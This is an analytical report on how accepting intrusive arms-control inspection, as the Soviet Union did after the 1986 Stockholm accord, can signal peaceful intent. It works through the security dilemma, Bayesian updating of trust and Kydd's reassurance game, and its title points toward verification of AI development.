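# Accepting intrusive inspection as a costly signal of peaceful intent, from Gorbachev's arms control to AI verification

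## Why peaceful intent is hard to prove

On 22 September 1986, thirty-five states meeting in Stockholm adopted an agreement on military activities in Europe. It gave each state the right to inspect suspicious troop movements on another's territory, and the host could not refuse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its own borders. Inspection had been the most contentious issue of the talks, as Hotta (2021) recounts, and Moscow gave way only after Mikhail Gorbachev took office in 1985.

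For decades Soviet governments had seen foreign inspectors mainly as collectors of intelligence. Kokeyev and Androsov, two Soviet foreign ministry officials, explained why in their history *Verification* (1990). The United States was ahead in nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, and Moscow did not want inspectors cataloguing its arms while nobody was disarming. It also rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" plan because knowing where Soviet strategic sites were would help the Americans target them.

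Once the Stockholm accord allowed inspections, Washington had to decide what Soviet acceptance of them showed. President Reagan welcomed the accord on condition that the parties carried it out faithfully (Reagan Library, 1986). Nine days later the chief American negotiator, Robert Barry, testified before the congressional Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe. Its chairman, Senator Alfonse D'Amato, commended Barry for getting the Soviets to make these commitments but also questioned Soviet sincerity (*Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). In *The Dangers of Overselling the Mini-Summit*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Weinrod and Tsypkin (1986) saw in Gorbachev a talent for repackaging old policies. A year later, in *Gorbachev's Gameplan*, Gates (1987), then deputy director of the CIA, told Reagan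 that the Soviet leader needed a "breathing space" to revive the economy and meant the country to come out of it a stronger adversary. Editors who later published the memorandum, knowing how events had turned out, judged that Gates had read Gorbachev "almost completely wrong".

A state that wants only to be safe may try to prove it by letting a rival inspect what it would rather hide. The Soviet Union is the best-known example, and governments could face the same choice over AI development. The question in both cases is which features of an inspection make accepting it evidence of peaceful intent, and which only make it unpleasant.

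### The security dilemma

Peaceful states have trouble proving their intent because of the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?*. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the usual definition, that much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering others, but states rarely have that option. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When a British prime minister assured the Japanese between the wars that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure, he may well have meant it, but Britain's ships were still a threat.

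Cooperation between states can fail even if none of them is greedy. Jervis used Rousseau's Stag Hunt to illustrate this. Several hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts, and each prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit does better to leave too, so suspicion alone can ruin a hunt that everyone wanted to succeed. States face the same problem because no higher authority can make them cooperate.

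The resulting hostility need not come from paranoia. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that even an unbiased observer who is unsure of a rival's aims should become more afraid when the rival builds up its arms. Misjudgment can make the hostility worse, because officials who think their own peacefulness is obvious will take a rival's alarm as evidence of bad intentions. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Secretary of State Dean Acheson that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty, much as only burglars fear a law against burglary, and Acheson agreed. Jervis quotes the exchange as an example of failing to see the dilemma.

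### Two readings of a rival

A government that sees a rival arming may think the rival is frightened and caught in a spiral of mutual fear, in which case it makes sense to reassure it. Or the government may think the rival wants to expand and will stop only where it meets resistance, in which case it makes sense to deter it. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) showed that the second view assumes a great deal about the rival: that it is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, knows well that the defender means no harm, and will treat any concession as weakness.

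Misjudging a state's intent is harmful whether the state is frightened or aggressive. Threats confirm a frightened state's fears, while concessions help an aggressor get what it wants. Jervis's example of the second mistake is the British governments that believed Hitler had limited grievances.

A state often can't tell from a rival's actions whether its intent is peaceful. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, observed that the same hostile acts can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Friendly acts are ambiguous too, since even a government ready to return a concession may suspect that the other side is trying to lull it. Historians with access to archives also struggle to determine motives. Nikita Khrushchev apparently put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the West over Berlin, which looks offensive. But Jervis thinks Khrushchev's aims in Berlin were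 mostly to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons and to shore up East Germany, which looks defensive.

Theorists simplify this problem by assuming two types of state. A *security-seeking* state would rather return a rival's restraint than exploit it, while an *expansionist* state would rather exploit it. Each state knows its own type but has to guess the other's. In this literature, *trust* means the probability that one state assigns to the other being security-seeking. A trust of 0.2 means that the state sees a one-in-five chance that its rival is security-seeking.

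The scheme is crude. Glaser pointed out that a state can be both greedy and insecure, and that greed comes in degrees. Jervis added that few states are entirely content with things as they are, and that some feel safe only when they are stronger than their neighbours, so no reasonable concession would reassure them. He still found the distinction between greedy and insecure states usable. It at least specifies what an observer is trying to learn from an act such as the Soviet one.

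### Cheap talk and costly signals

A rival learns little when a security-seeking state announces that it is peaceful, because an expansionist state gains from being thought peaceful and will make the same announcement. A statement or offer that either type of state can make without giving anything up is called *cheap talk*.

Soviet verification policy before Gorbachev shows how a state could endorse inspection with little immediate obligation. In 1959 Khrushchev proposed general and complete disarmament within four years, after which international inspectors would have free access everywhere. Since this access would come only after the world had disarmed, the offer committed Moscow to very little in the meantime. The superpowers also agreed to the Outer Space Treaty, which opens every station on the Moon to visits by the other parties. Kokeyev and Androsov remark that states accepted principles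 of verification when they were unlikely to have to apply them soon. Even the programme of 15 January 1986, in which Moscow said it was ready for on-site inspection and any further measures, was at that point only a declaration.

A state's actions are evidence of peaceful intent only if an insincere state would be less willing to take them. Many actions don't meet that condition, so Barry was not quite right when he told the commission, about Soviet promises of openness, that "it is not what you say but what you do that counts."

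Suppose a landlord is choosing between tenants who all promise to look after the flat, and one offers a large refundable deposit. A careful tenant expects to get the money back, while a careless one expects to lose it, so the offer is evidence that the tenant is careful. A non-refundable fee of the same size is a bigger sacrifice, because the money is certainly gone, but it costs careful and careless tenants the same amount, so the landlord learns only that the applicant wants the flat.

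The deposit is a *costly signal*, an act that the sincere type is more willing to take than the insincere type because the insincere type loses more by it. Between states, a common example is giving up weapons that are useful mainly for attack. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) formalizes the idea. In its model, reassurance can work if trustworthy states will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Whether accepting inspectors resembles the deposit or the fee depends on what the inspectors will see and which type of state minds their seeing it.

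### Inspectors and satellites

*On-site inspection* means that foreign inspectors examine a state's territory, forces or facilities in person. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the Stockholm rules allowed a team of four to spend 48 hours in a designated area, counting tanks and troops from the ground, the air or both.

The alternative is *national technical means*, the diplomatic term for monitoring from outside, chiefly by satellite. The US-Soviet arms agreements of the 1970s relied on it. Even after the Soviet Union came to accept inspection, Kokeyev and Androsov ranked it the most important method because it gives each side its own information without intruding on military or commercial secrets. They also noted that many states have no such satellites and that even the best equipment cannot rule out disputes over what it has detected.

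Inspectors on the ground need a state's permission, which it can refuse, while a satellite passes overhead whether or not the state agrees. Satellite photographs may reveal a good deal about the state's forces, but the fact that someone took them reveals nothing about its willingness to be watched. A promise not to jam satellites or hide weapons from them does involve some consent, so it could reveal a little about that willingness.

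Inspection can therefore serve two purposes, which people often confuse. One is to catch violations. Wheeler, Baker and Considine describe this as the purpose of verification in *Trust or verification?* (2016), and add that any militarily significant breach must be detected early enough for the other side to respond. Jervis had the same purpose in mind in 1978 when he wrote that inspection devices can ease the security dilemma by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of danger. He conceded that even a perfect system cannot guarantee what a state will want later.

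Accepting inspection can also reveal a state's intent, even before any inspector arrives, and this is the function that matters here. But if peaceful and expansionist states would both sign a given agreement, signing it doesn't show which kind a state is, even though the inspectors might catch every violation for years. Acceptance also can't reveal intent if the inspectors could never find anything, because an expansionist state would lose nothing by admitting them.

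Wheeler and colleagues argue that leaders accept intrusive verification only when they already expect the other side to behave decently, since opening up makes them vulnerable. If so, Soviet acceptance was evidence that Gorbachev had come to trust Reagan. Whether Reagan should therefore have trusted Gorbachev is a separate question, which depends on how an expansionist Soviet leader would have responded to the same offer.

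### How far acceptance should raise trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let *t* be trust before the offer of inspection, *p* the share of security-seeking states that would accept it, and *q* the share of expansionist states that would. Trust after an acceptance is then

*t* × *p* / (*t* × *p* + (1 − *t*) × *q*).

The numerator is the chance that a state is security-seeking and accepts inspection, and the denominator is the chance that a state of any type accepts it.

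In an invented example, trust, meaning the probability that a rival is security-seeking, starts at 0.2, and 90% of security-seeking states would accept inspection. Out of 100 possible rivals, 20 are security-seeking, and 18 of those accept. If 30% of the 80 expansionists also accept, that adds 24 acceptances, and trust after an acceptance is 18 out of 42, or 0.43. If 60% of the expansionists accept, that adds 48 instead, and trust rises only to 18 out of 66, or 0.27.

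If the inspection were much harsher, and half of the states in each group that would have accepted the first version refused this one, acceptance would still raise trust to 0.43, as before, even though it would look far more impressive.

| Security-seeking states that accept | Expansionist states that accept | Trust after acceptance | Trust after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.43 | 0.03 |
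| 90% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 45% | 15% | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The strength of acceptance as evidence therefore depends on the difference between the types, specifically the ratio of *p* to *q*. The second and third rows have the same gap of 30 percentage points, but the ratio is 1.5 in the second and 3 in the third. The added pain in the third row makes refusal weaker evidence of bad intentions, because most peaceful states would also refuse.

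Repeated concessions can build trust. If a state makes three separate concessions, each three times as likely to come from a peaceful state as from an expansionist one, trust rises from 0.2 to 0.43, then 0.69, then 0.87. This assumes that each concession is independent evidence, which is doubtful, because an expansionist state that accepts the first inspection to buy time probably has the same reason to accept the next.

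The formula takes *p* and *q* as given, but the main disagreement in Washington was over their values. Gates did not discuss inspection in his memorandum, but a leader willing to make real arms cuts to gain a breathing space might well admit inspectors for the same purpose, which would imply a high *q*. The first Reagan administration had gone further. According to Wheeler and colleagues, it treated even a record of Soviet compliance as mimicry that concealed the real cheating. That amounts to setting *q* equal to *p*, as in the last row of the table, where accepting inspection cannot change anyone's mind.

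Theorists known as offensive realists reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They hold that states can almost never be confident of one another's intentions and must plan for the worst. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, reply that a rational government cannot simply ignore evidence of another state's intentions. They call a signal credible when peaceful states are more likely to send it than hostile ones. How far policymakers revise their beliefs in response is a separate, empirical question.

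## How a risky first step can separate the two types

To apply Bayes' rule to a rival's concession, a government must estimate how likely each type of state would have been to make it. Kydd found a way to derive those likelihoods from what each type wants. He set out the theory in his 2000 article and developed it in chapter 7 of his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In both, he treats reassurance as a two-round game in which the first round can serve as a test before the main round.

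### The reassurance game

Two states play a two-round game, each starting with the same trust, *t*, in the other. In each round, both choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. After the first round, each sees the other's move and revises its trust. Kydd's example, which Yoder (2026) quotes in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, is a trade treaty followed by a more important security treaty.

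The two types differ only in whether they prefer mutual cooperation or exploiting a rival that cooperates. A security-seeking state likes mutual cooperation best, followed by exploiting its rival, mutual defection, and being exploited. Rousseau's stag hunters have the same preferences. An expansionist state reverses the first two, as do players in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Walsh (2007), who summarizes the model in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, calls the two types "nice" and "mean".

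Kydd assumes that being exploited is equally bad for both types, since even an expansionist state values its own security. Yoder and Haynes explain that both types therefore run the same risk when they cooperate, but cooperating also means giving up the chance to exploit the other state, which only the expansionist wants to do.

Numbers make the game easier to follow. Yoder and Haynes used these payoffs for the second round when they had people play the game for money:

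| Outcome for a state | Security-seeking | Expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| It exploits the other | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The other exploits it | 0 | 0 |

The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, the *stakes*. If α is 0.2, the first round matters a fifth as much as the second, and if α is 2, it matters twice as much.

Without a first round, mistrust could easily prevent two security-seeking states from cooperating. A security-seeking state that cooperates in a single round gets 1 if the other side is also security-seeking and cooperates, and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is *t*, its level of trust in the other side. If it defects, its expected payoff is 2/3 × *t* + 1/3 × (1 − *t*), or (1 + *t*)/3. Cooperating is better only if *t* is at least 1/2. Two security-seeking states that each have a trust of 1/3 will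 therefore defect, although both would have preferred mutual cooperation. A first round gives them a chance to discover that they share this preference.

### Four ways the game can go

Game theorists look for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Yoder and Haynes describe four equilibria for Kydd's game. Which one applies depends on how much the states trust each other at the start and how much is at stake in the first round.

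When trust is high and the first-round stakes are low, both types cooperate in the first round. Security-seeking states are confident enough to cooperate in the second round whatever they learn in the first, so an expansionist state has good reason to cooperate at first and then exploit them when more is at stake. Because the types *pool*, or act alike, a cooperative first move reveals nothing about which type a state is.

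When trust is low and the stakes are high, both types defect throughout. An expansionist state never wanted to cooperate, and a security-seeking one has too much to lose if it has misjudged its rival. Offensive realists think most of world politics looks like this.

When trust and stakes are both low, the first move separates the two types only partly. Suppose trust is 1/3. If every expansionist state mimicked a security-seeking one by cooperating in the first round, cooperation would leave trust at 1/3, security-seeking states would still defect in the second round, and mimicry would gain nothing. But if no expansionist state mimicked, cooperation would be completely convincing, and an expansionist state could gain a lot by mimicking. So expansionists mimic some of the time. A security-seeking state will cooperate in the second round only if trust reaches at least 1/2, which by Bayes' rule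 requires that no more than half of the expansionists mimic. Even then, security-seeking states cooperate in the second round only some of the time, and an expansionist state sometimes fools one.

In the fourth equilibrium, the types *separate*. Security-seeking states cooperate in the first round and expansionist states defect, so each state knows the other's type when the second round begins. Two security-seeking states can then cooperate on the most important issue. When trust is low, this requires intermediate stakes in the first round, large enough to deter an expansionist state from cooperating but small enough for a security-seeking state to risk.

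In a fifth equilibrium, which exists at any level of trust and for any stakes, everyone defects in both rounds. Yoder and Haynes set it aside, as Kydd does, because states that trust each other enough are unlikely to settle on defection when both would do better by cooperating. That seems reasonable, but it means the calculation below shows only where separation is possible, not that two suspicious governments would achieve it.

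### Which stakes separate the types

How large does the first step have to be? The following calculation is this report's own and uses the payoffs in the table above.

Suppose both states expect a security-seeking state to cooperate in the first round and an expansionist state to defect. Each will then infer its rival's type from that first move. The types will separate only if each type, knowing this, prefers the move expected of it.

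Consider the expansionist state first. If its rival cooperates, mimicking a peaceful state earns it 2/3 × α in the first round instead of α. If its rival defects, mimicking earns it 0 instead of 1/3 × α. It loses α/3 in either case. What it hopes to gain is a victim in the second round. With probability *t* the rival is security-seeking, takes the mimic for a friend and cooperates, and the mimic gets 1 instead of the 1/3 it would have got from mutual defection. That is a gain of 2/3 with probability *t*, or 2*t*/3 on average. The expansionist state refuses to mimic when the loss is at least as large as the expected gain:

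α/3 ≥ 2*t*/3, which simplifies to **α ≥ 2*t***.

A security-seeking state faces a different first round. With probability *t* its rival is also security-seeking, and cooperating then earns α instead of 2/3 × α, a gain of α/3. With probability 1 − *t* the rival is expansionist, and cooperating earns 0 instead of 1/3 × α, a loss of α/3. The average loss is (1 − *t*) × α/3 minus *t* × α/3, or (1 − 2*t*) × α/3. In return, with probability *t*, the state gets mutual cooperation in the second round, worth 1, where it would otherwise have had mutual defection, worth 1/3. Its expected gain is again 2*t*/3. It accepts the risk when

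(1 − 2*t*) × α/3 ≤ 2*t*/3, which simplifies to **α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*)**.

Once *t* reaches 1/2, cooperating in the first round is worthwhile on its own and carries no average loss, so the stakes have no upper limit.

With trust at 1/3, both conditions hold when α, the weight of the first round relative to the second, is between 2/3 and 2. If the rounds matter equally (α = 1), a security-seeking state expects about 0.89 over the two rounds from cooperating first and 0.78 from defecting first, so it cooperates. An expansionist state expects 0.78 from cooperating first and 0.89 from defecting first, so it defects. If α falls to 0.4, the expansionist state expects 0.64 from cooperating first and 0.56 from defecting, so it cooperates too and the first move no longer separates the two types. If α rises to 3, both types defect, because the security-seeking state expects 1.56 from cooperating first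 and 1.67 from defecting.

These limits match the predictions Yoder and Haynes list for their own combinations of trust and stakes. At a trust of 1/3, for instance, they expect mimicry at stakes of 0.6 and separation at 0.8 and 1. Their highest stakes value, 2, is exactly at the upper limit, where a security-seeking state is indifferent, and they count it as mutual defection.

The same limits mark off the other equilibria.

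| Trust and stakes | Security-seeking states that cooperate first | Expansionist states that cooperate first |
|---|---|---|
| *t* at least 1/2, α below 2*t* | All | All |
| *t* below 1/2, α below 2*t* | All | Some |
| α from 2*t* to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), with no upper limit once *t* reaches 1/2 | All | None |
| *t* below 1/2, α above 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) | None | None |

The last two columns are the *p* and *q* of Bayes' rule. The same friendly act can be worthless, moderately informative or conclusive as evidence, depending on the row. An observer who sees only that a rival has cooperated can't tell which row applies without also judging the stakes and the rival's expectations.

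The two types also have the same expected gain in the second round, 2*t*/3, so only the first round separates them. An expansionist state loses α/3 by cooperating in that round, whatever its rival does. A security-seeking state loses that amount only if the rival exploits it, and gains if the rival cooperates, because it prefers mutual cooperation. For inspection to work the same way, accepting it would have to deprive an expansionist state of an opportunity that a security-seeking state would not miss.

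### A suitable step for any level of trust

For any trust above zero and below 1/2, 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) is larger than 2*t* because the divisor is between zero and one. So with these payoffs there is always some first step that a security-seeking state would take and an expansionist state would not. Kydd drew the same conclusion from his general model. In a passage of the 2005 book that Yoder and Haynes quote, he writes that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", provided they choose the right signals. The more they distrust each other, the smaller their first step has to be.

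A low *t* makes a security-seeking state more cautious, but it also makes mimicry less attractive to an expansionist state. An expansionist state that thinks nearly all its rivals are expansionists has little hope of finding a victim, so a small sacrifice is enough to deter it from mimicry, and the first step can be smaller.

The difficulty is how quickly the range shrinks:

| Trust (*t*) | Smallest stakes that separate | Largest stakes that separate |
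|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | No limit |

The largest workable step is three times the smallest when trust is 1/3, but only a quarter larger when trust is 0.1. Suppose two security-seeking governments with a trust of 0.1 settle on a first step with stakes of 0.22. If they have misjudged the stakes by a fifth in either direction, the step falls outside the workable range. They also need to be right about trust, since a step of that size separates the types only if trust is between about 0.09 and 0.11. No government knows its own confidence in a rival that precisely, let alone the rival's confidence in it.

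Real measures also come in a limited number of sizes. A step as important as everything that might follow it (α = 1) separates the types only when trust is between 1/4 and 1/2. Below 1/4, security-seeking states refuse it too. Governments can divide some measures into smaller ones, for example by opening one base to inspectors before opening the rest, but a very small measure may look like a publicity gesture.

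When trust is low, a government unsure how large a first step to take has some reason to start small. If the step is too small, some expansionists will mimic peaceful states by taking it, but cooperation is still partly informative. If the step is too large, nobody takes it and nobody learns anything. The drawback of starting small is that a friendly response may come from an expansionist.

Kydd also argued that if a suitable signal is always available, a failure of reassurance most naturally means that at least one of the parties was not a security seeker. Yoder cites the passage as an example of how confident the early literature was. This conclusion looks less secure. It is fair when the range of suitable signals is wide, but when the range is as narrow as it is at a trust of 0.1, two peaceful states could easily fail because they tried a step slightly too large. If each then followed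 Kydd's reading, it would take the other's refusal as evidence of hostility, even though a peaceful state would also have refused.

Yoder and Haynes note that in Kydd's own model, the range already shrinks as trust falls. They therefore don't treat their low-trust players' poor results as refuting the model's logic, but they reject Kydd's claim that the starting level of trust doesn't affect whether reassurance is feasible.

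### Too cheap or too dangerous

Some offensive realists, including Evan Montgomery in *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006) and Sebastian Rosato in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), deny that suitable signals exist in practice. They argue that when states are insecure, any gesture risky enough to convince a rival would leave a peaceful state dangerously exposed, so it will not make the gesture. When exploitation is difficult or unlikely, a peaceful state can cooperate safely, but so can a hostile one that wants to hide its intentions until a better opportunity comes. Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem" because the conditions for a convincing signal are rarely just right.

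The objection has some force for weapons purchases. A state can try to show that it has no designs on its neighbours by buying only defensive weapons. Yoder points out that a peaceful state gives up nothing by doing this if defensive weapons are more efficient and rivals can tell them apart from offensive ones. But under those conditions a moderately expansionist state will often do the same, and only the most aggressive states reveal themselves by buying offensive weapons. If offensive weapons are more efficient, forgoing them is better evidence of peaceful intent, but the peaceful state gets a weaker defence for its money.

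Kydd's answer is in his 2005 book, published a year before Montgomery's article. Raising the stakes makes cooperation riskier for every state, but it deters expansionists more than security seekers. A security-seeking state has more to gain from cooperating than an equally frightened expansionist, which also has to give up the chance to exploit the other side. As the stakes rise from zero, the expansionist therefore stops cooperating first. Kydd was also one of four scholars who replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (2015), an exchange in the journal *International Security*.

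Kydd has the stronger logical argument. The objection assumes that every signal is either too small to be convincing or too dangerous to send, but the calculation above shows a gap between the two, from 0.20 to 0.25. That gap is too narrow to be much help to a foreign minister. The objection therefore still has weight as a claim that badly frightened states will seldom find a suitable step in practice, which Kydd's proof that one exists does not settle.

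Yoder takes a position between the two. He accepts that credible reassurance is possible but argues that the usual models make it look easier than it is, partly because they count only the dangers that come from the rival. A state that cuts its forces to reassure one neighbour is also weaker against every other neighbour, even if it is peaceful. The more a signal would harm a peaceful state, the more likely that state is to choose weaker gestures that an expansionist could imitate.

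### Where real diplomacy departs from the game

The players in Kydd's model can only cooperate or defect, and they cannot set the stakes. Diplomats usually have more choice. A state that wants to be believed can offer more than its rival has asked for, and a suspicious state can ask for the concession that an expansionist would find hardest to make. The model allows neither, so it gives negotiators little guidance on how to design a signal or test a rival with a well-chosen demand. This limitation matters for inspection because the parties bargain over how many visits to allow, how much warning to give and which places to exclude, and a government can learn a good deal from which of these terms the other side resists.

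The model has only two types, so it also leaves out the degrees of greed that Glaser pointed to. Yoder reports that models of reassurance consistently find that the greediest states reveal themselves, because they would rather try for what they want now than wait. Moderately greedy states are harder to detect. A real-world signal may therefore show that the sender is not among the greediest states without showing that it is content with what it has.

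The argument also depends on a state's type being the same in both rounds, so that good conduct over trade is evidence about conduct over security. Yoder objects that two states can have compatible aims on one issue and incompatible aims on another. An observer may not even know which issue lies behind a given act. China's claims in the South China Sea could be about natural resources or national identity, which would matter little to the United States, or about control of sea lanes, which would matter a great deal. A state with large ambitions has reason to encourage the more harmless reading, as Nazi Germany did in the 1930s by presenting its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. An observer can also overestimate how far two states' aims conflict. Britain had several quarrels with the United States in the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century, but once these were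 settled in America's favor, the two countries turned out to agree on most of what Britain cared about.

A concession is better evidence when it concerns the same issue as the later cooperation. A state reveals more to its rival about its intentions with missiles by admitting inspectors to its missile bases than by lowering its tariffs.

In the game, each state acts as a single person with one level of trust. Walsh dropped that assumption and considered states in which two domestic players can each block a change of policy. A steady run of costly signals should bring their views together if they disagree only because one trusts the rival less, but better evidence about the rival will not help if they want different things. Walsh's example is Washington's response to Gorbachev, which was generous on political questions and grudging on economic aid. That difference is hard to explain if a single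 decision-maker with one view of Soviet intentions set the policy. The state sending the signal could be divided in the same way. In the worked example, a leader whose trust is 1/3 would accept stakes of up to 2, but a defence ministry whose trust is 0.1 would refuse anything above 0.25. If the ministry has a veto, the rival may see a refusal and wrongly conclude that the leader is expansionist.

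In Kydd's model, states know which acts the other side will regard as cooperative. Haynes and Yoder, in *Offsetting Uncertainty*, modelled issues where this depends on what the receiving state wants, and found that honest behaviour is more likely when neither state knows the other's preferences. This makes sense, since a state that doesn't know what its rival would welcome has little idea what to fake. Inspection probably doesn't benefit much from this effect, because an expansionist state knows which act would look friendly when its rival has spent years demanding access to military sites.

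### When power is shifting

We have assumed so far that the second round is worth a fixed amount. But a state that expects to grow stronger may gain more by exploiting its rival later than by doing so now. Yoder considers this a serious barrier to reassurance that models like Kydd's leave out.

A weak state often behaves well because it has no choice, so its conduct is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong. A rising state with hostile aims also has a reason to deceive. If it reveals those aims early, a stronger rival may act to stop its rise, while cooperating lets it wait for better conditions.

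A small change to the worked example shows how this can prevent separation. Suppose that an expansionist state expects to be stronger by the second round, so that exploiting its rival will then be worth 1.2 to it instead of 1, with everything else unchanged. A successful mimic now gains 1.2 minus 1/3, or about 0.87, and the smallest stakes that will deter mimicry rise from 2*t* to 2.6*t*. The largest stakes that a security-seeking state will accept do not change. With trust at 1/3, the types can still separate at stakes between about 0.87 and 2. With trust at 0.1, however, the first step would have to be at least 0.26 to deter an expansionist and at most 0.25 to be acceptable to a security seeker. No first step can separate the types when trust is below about 0.12.

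So a suitable signal exists at every level of trust only under certain conditions. In the original payoffs, an expansionist state gains exactly as much from fooling a rival in the second round as a security-seeking state gains from finding a partner. If the expansionist state gains more, the most distrustful states, which need a signal most, are no longer guaranteed a suitable one. The argument in Kydd's 2000 article also depends on trustworthy states being more willing to take risks, and whether they are depends on the particular states and the particular step.

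Governments worry most about the intentions of rising states, according to Yoder, because a declining state will be less able to do harm later and has probably already shown its preferences when it was most powerful. The Soviet Union looked like a declining power in 1986. But if Gates was right to warn that Moscow wanted time to recover, then its weakness was temporary, and its concessions deserved the same suspicion as a rising state's.

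Yoder's main example is China in the early 2000s. China had done little by then to challenge the existing international order. A China content with that order would have behaved this way, but a hostile China might have too, because cooperating with American-led institutions kept its economy growing and gave Washington no reason to contain it. American observers could not tell which type they faced, so the United States hedged, competing with China to some degree while continuing to deal with it.

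According to Yoder, signals in formal models of shifting power can remain informative enough to prevent all-out preventive war between states with compatible aims. When the shift in power is large, however, signals often fail to separate the two types completely, and the remaining doubt leads to costly competition short of war.

In the same models, the stronger state can make a rising rival's behaviour more revealing in two ways. It can adopt a limited form of containment and keep to it however the rival behaves. An expansionist rival then gains less by pretending to be peaceful, because it faces some opposition even if it behaves well. Alternatively, the stronger state can withdraw from a region, which gives a rival that wants the region less reason to hide its aims. Both policies have serious drawbacks, because containment harms a rival that may be peaceful and withdrawal gives an expansionist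 one an opportunity.

The ordinary diplomatic practice of answering cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility has a similar drawback. Haynes and Yoder (2024) examined it in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, using British foreign policy before the First World War as an illustration. Prompt rewards encourage even hostile states to cooperate for the time being, which is useful but makes cooperation less informative about a state's intentions. A government that rewards good behaviour less readily can put more faith in the cooperative signals it receives, but it gives up some short-term cooperation from hostile states.

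## Which costs of inspection reveal intent

Accepting inspection is harder to judge than a cooperative first move in Kydd's game, because a state that admits inspectors gives up several things at once, and most of them matter as much to a peaceful state as to an expansionist one.

### What a state gives up

Inspectors see things that have nothing to do with cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites a 1951 CIA estimate of what would happen if the superpowers inspected each other's forces. The CIA thought more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but also expose more American secrets. It also expected inspectors to pick up "collateral" information on subjects such as the host's economy and troop training, and judged that the United States would gain more of this because Soviet society was more closed. A state's loss from such exposure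 depends on how much it normally keeps hidden, so a peaceful but secretive government may lose more than an expansionist one with a free press.

Some of what inspectors learn could help an enemy attack. According to a 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their online appendix, the Soviets worried mainly that access to their territory "might yield additional target information" for a strike on their forces. An expansionist state counting on surprise would mind such exposure a great deal, but so would a frightened security-seeking state, which thinks an attack is likely and may have weaker forces to protect. There is no general reason to expect this cost to be higher for the expansionist state.

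A state's willingness to reveal targets may be better evidence of how it views its rival than of its own intentions. Wheeler and colleagues take it as a sign of trust. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, thinks doubt can be enough. In her account, a government that is nearly certain its rival would cheat makes no agreement, but one that has become unsure may take the risk if monitoring is intensive. On either view, a state could accept inspection because of what it believes about its rival's intentions, regardless of its own.

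A leader may also lose standing with the army or the security services. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that governments believe a rival's reassurances when its leaders have risked their political position by defying such groups. He examined nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War and classed the American assessment as correct in five. His theory explains why policymakers believe a signal but leaves open whether an insincere leader would have been less willing to send it. Genuine military resistance is still some evidence that the leader is sincere, because a leader who plans to cheat can tell the generals in private, giving them less reason to object. It is weaker evidence if the officers would resist inspectors under any leader, as Soviet commanders might have done to avoid embarrassment.

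Losing the chance to cheat is the one loss from inspection that should regularly hurt an expansionist state more than a security-seeking one. In theory, only an expansionist state wants to cheat, and a state that never planned to build a secret missile factory loses nothing if inspectors could find one. In practice, a fearful security-seeking state might also want a few hidden missiles in case its rival cheats first.

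### When only a security-seeking state accepts

The following calculation, which is this report's own illustration, shows how these costs combine. Suppose an agreement is worth *B* to either type of state. Inspection has an *exposure cost*, *s*, which is what the state loses because inspectors learn its legitimate secrets, including any that would help an attacker. An expansionist state would also get a *cheating gain*, *g*, from the forbidden activity, and inspection stops a share *p* of that gain. (In the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule, *p* was the share of security-seeking states that accept. Here it measures how well the inspection works.)

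A security-seeking state gets *B* − *s* if it accepts and nothing if it refuses, so it accepts when

***B* − *s* > 0.**

An expansionist state that refuses carries on with the forbidden activity and gets *g*. If it accepts, it gets *B* − *s* plus whatever part of the cheating gain the inspectors fail to stop, which is (1 − *p*) × *g*. Accepting is better only when

***B* − *s* > *p* × *g*.**

Let *B* be 10 and *g* be 12.

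| Exposure cost (*s*) | Share of cheating stopped (*p*) | *B* − *s* | *p* × *g* | Security-seeking state | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | Accepts | Refuses |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 6 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 11 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Refuses | Refuses |

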